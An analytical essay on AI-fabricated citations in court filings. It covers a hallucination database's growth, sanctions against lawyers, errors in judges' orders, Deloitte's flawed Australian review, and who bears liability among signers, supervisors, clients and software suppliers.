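Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on material an AI had made up. It also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged. The database had about 712 entries at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

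Robert also reports that cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, which is plausible, but part of the decline may disappear. The four figures add up to 1,390, while the database has grown by about 1,620 since late December, so more than 200 of the additions seem to be older decisions that he found later. He will probably find more decisions from the recent quarters in the same way.

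Penalties have become more varied and the most severe are now much harsher, but the typical fine is still small. Vaquill AI counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026. Only 158 had a dollar figure above $1, with a median of $3,000, less than the fine in *Mata*. The largest was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Professional sanctions appeared in 116 entries. Severe penalties aren't entirely new, though. In November 2023, a Colorado lawyer who had falsely blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, most of it on probation.

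Oregon's Court of Appeals fines lawyers $500 to $1,000 per error, according to an Oregonian report reproduced in *Oregon Appeals Court Rules AI 'Hallucinations' are 'Design Flaws'* (fackel, 2026). In March 2026, a lawyer who had filed 15 false citations and nine invented quotations faced a fine of up to $16,500. He argued that he had relied on a paralegal's research, and the court replied that he should at least have known the risk. It still reduced the fine to $10,000 because he had been ill. The schedule of fines is a rule in Kaplow's sense, and the judges departed from it within four months of adopting it.

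In other courts, the penalty depends on how the lawyer responds after someone notices the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), another appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It too thought that an early apology and disclosure might have reduced the penalty.

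The harshest of these rulings was against a client. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case, the defendant's lawyer filed invented cases three times, twice after the court began questioning him about them. Fourteen of the 60 cases in his first brief did not exist. He told the judge he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) adds that in October the judge ordered him to pay $38,877.59 towards the costs of the lawyer who had reported him.

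The client may have a negligence claim against him, but it had no practical way to check his citations and lost far more than most of the lawyers in the database.

### Corrections that left the argument alone

Several lawyers got into further trouble by fixing a citation but not the claim it supported. In *Couvrette*, according to Vaquill AI, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law in place, and the judge called it a coverup. When a lawyer learns that a case she cited for a rule is imaginary, she has to find out whether the rule exists.

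Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his filing were false. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, which were real. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a Louisiana lawyer asked Claude to fix fabricated quotations a clerk had found in his draft, then filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but also granted part of his motion. Charlotin told the news agency AFP, the paper's source, that lawyers sometimes win despite hallucinations because they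 were right on the merits. Whether a citation is genuine therefore doesn't settle whether the interpretation is correct.

### Errors in the court's own orders

Courts have made the same mistakes. In 2025 two US federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to help prepare orders that contained errors (PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (2026)). In New Jersey, an intern working for Judge Julien Neals had used ChatGPT to research a securities case. In Mississippi, a clerk working for Judge Henry Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order in a dispute about a state law on diversity programmes. That order named parties who weren't in the case and referred to statements that weren't in the record.

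Lawyers for the parties noticed the errors, and both judges withdrew their orders. In letters to a senator, each explained that his chambers had released a draft before the usual review. Neals said the intern had broken his policy against using AI, which he put in writing only afterward. Wingate began requiring a second clerk to check every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

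These are sensible fixes, and the people in charge made them instead of demanding them of the intern or the clerk. Still, the parties had to pay lawyers to find a court's mistakes. Because of judicial immunity, they could not recover that money from the judges, whereas lawyers who made comparable errors paid their opponents' costs.

In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judgment cited case law that didn't exist, which raised the possibility that the judge had used generative AI. Global News reports that the episode added to the urgency behind the Quebec courts' August guidelines.

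In two other cases, the court set aside the decision that contained the errors. In April 2026, Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. Charlotin's entry lists four invented cases and one invented scholarly work. In May, in *Payne v. State*, a criminal case, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court order that cited two fabricated cases and misrepresented two others. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as responsible for the AI material. The prosecutor may not appear before the Supreme Court for six months. The entry records no comparable restriction on the judge, who had the last opportunity to check the order.

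### Analysis that a department bought

Organisations also buy interpretation from consultants, and a failure can then go unnoticed by both the consultant and the client. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of a computer system that penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or other obligations. The department had agreed to pay Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review. One question was whether the system's rules matched the legislation, the question officials had avoided during Robodebt.

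Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's review cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the Federal Court case that had ended Robodebt. A corrected version appeared in October and disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed. Rudge was sceptical because, for some claims, several real references had replaced a single invented one, which suggested to him that the original claims were not based on any particular evidence. The lawyers in *Couvrette* had left a similar doubt. A conclusion can be right even if its footnotes are wrong, but the department had also paid for the reasons.

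Deloitte could have caught the errors before it delivered the review, and the officials who accepted it could have caught them too. No one at either organisation is publicly known to have lost anything as a result. The refund went to the department, although people facing penalties most needed the review to be reliable.

### Signers, supervisors and suppliers

| Failure | Individuals | Supervisors and leaders | Organisation or client |
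|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Two officials found corrupt but not prosecuted | Minister cleared of corruption; two former department heads in breach of the code of conduct | Government liable for about A$2.4 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts |
| *Mata* | Two lawyers fined | No separate penalty | Firm shared the $5,000 fine |
| *Ayinde* | Lawyers referred to regulators | Told to take practical measures | No fine in this ruling |
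| *Flycatcher* | Lawyer ordered to pay $38,877.59 | No separate penalty | Client lost the case |
| US judges' orders | No public penalty for the intern or the clerk | Judges withdrew the orders and changed their procedures | Parties paid their own lawyers |
| Deloitte | Nobody named | Nobody named | Firm repaid part of its fee |

Individuals were held responsible most quickly when they had signed something. With a signature, investigators don't have to find out who in an organisation knew what, which took the Australian authorities more than six years after Robodebt ended. But a signature can also end an inquiry too early, because the person who signed a bad brief may have had a hundred others to sign.

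Courts have started to hold senior lawyers responsible for filings by the lawyers they supervise. In *Hill v. Workday* (April 2026), a federal judge in San Francisco fined a firm's managing partner $1,001 after a more junior lawyer filed a brief with a fake citation. The partner admitted that he hadn't reviewed the brief, although his name was on it. Realtid's *AI-hallucineringar skakar juridiken* reports the judge's view that managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that all of the firm's lawyers make accurate statements to the court. Fining the partner matches duty to control better than fining only the junior lawyer would. In the case Brinsa describes, by contrast, the firm's policy and training probably protected it.

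None of the failures in the table led to a payment by the company that made the software. The tool in *Hill v. Workday* was CoCounsel, which Thomson Reuters sells to lawyers. The managing partner had read the company's warning that the tool might make mistakes, which helped to show that he should have checked. In *Farris*, an April 2026 federal appeals case involving the same tool, the court wrote that the risk persists even when "trusted legal technology providers" sponsor a product. The court directed this lesson at lawyers, but one could equally ask what the provider had led them to expect.

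A supplier might be more exposed to liability if a customer relied on one of its promises. Lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that invented authorities had appeared in eight filings. The lawyer who had used the AI believed that the platform connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations, but Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that she was mistaken. If the supplier had advertised those features, she could have argued that it should share the cost, but the misunderstanding was her own.

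A few decisions about other kinds of software have gone further. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminates on grounds including age. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that he could sue Workday as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants. These rulings matter because they allow a claim against a maker of decision-support software, but they didn't decide whether the software discriminated or whether Workday must pay.

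Marcus, in *Google liable for hallucinations*, welcomed a 2026 decision that held Google responsible for false answers from its AI. He argues that a company can't advertise a brilliant machine and then blame users for believing it. This argument has some force for the public, who didn't agree to verify anything, but it is weaker for a lawyer, who has a professional duty to verify and whose contract with the supplier may limit what she can claim. The title of fackel's post about the Oregon fine suggests that the court treated hallucinations as design flaws, but the passages quoted in the post concern only the lawyer's duties.

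Most of these accounts leave out the person who relied on the professional. If a tool invents a case, the lawyer fails to notice and the client loses, the client can normally claim only from the lawyer, who then has to decide whether a claim against the supplier is worth bringing. The median penalty is $3,000, so it rarely would be. Little may be said about suppliers partly because most lawyers have lost so little so far.

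### What the case reports leave out

A count of reported failures doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many people used AI without a court noticing anything wrong. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 2% contain an invented case, and courts notice a quarter of those. The database gains 500 entries. The next year lawyers file 400,000, 1% contain an invented case, and courts again notice a quarter. The database gains 1,000 entries, even though the tools or the lawyers have become twice as reliable. If courts then noticed only an eighth, the number would fall back to 500 even if the share of documents with invented cases stayed at 1%.

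This makes it hard to choose between two views. Charlotin doubts that there are many cases "all things considered". The English barrister Matthew Lee still considers them a significant problem, one he had expected better technology to solve by now. In Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64% of entries involve people without lawyers and 18% involve lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that these figures don't establish which group makes more errors. Unrepresented people may use AI more often, or their opponents and judges may check their citations more carefully.

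The entries also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports a company's analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases. Invented citations accounted for 53%, misrepresentations of real cases for 26% and false quotations for 20%. A quick search exposes an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to show that a lawyer has misrepresented it, so tests of current software might well produce a different ranking.

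A poor interpretation is harder still to detect. If a brief cites real cases accurately but draws a weak conclusion from them, the other side will call the conclusion wrong, just as it would a sound one. The judge will accept or reject the conclusion and need not mention software in the ruling. If the judge accepts it, the mistake becomes part of the law until another court corrects it.

Errors about facts can be just as hard to notice. GSMinfo describes an English police officer who gave Microsoft Copilot a transcript of his conversation with a woman whose former husband had threatened her with a knife. He asked it to write a forceful, emotional statement in her name that would move the judge. Such a statement has no citations to check, and only the woman could say which of the feelings in it were hers.

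Finding errors also depends on someone having a reason to look. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to admit to AI errors in a New York bankruptcy filing in April 2026 because opposing lawyers found them. People who received Robodebt letters usually had no lawyer, and the department held the records. A citation checker would have found nothing wrong with those letters, since the tax figures were real and the division was correct.
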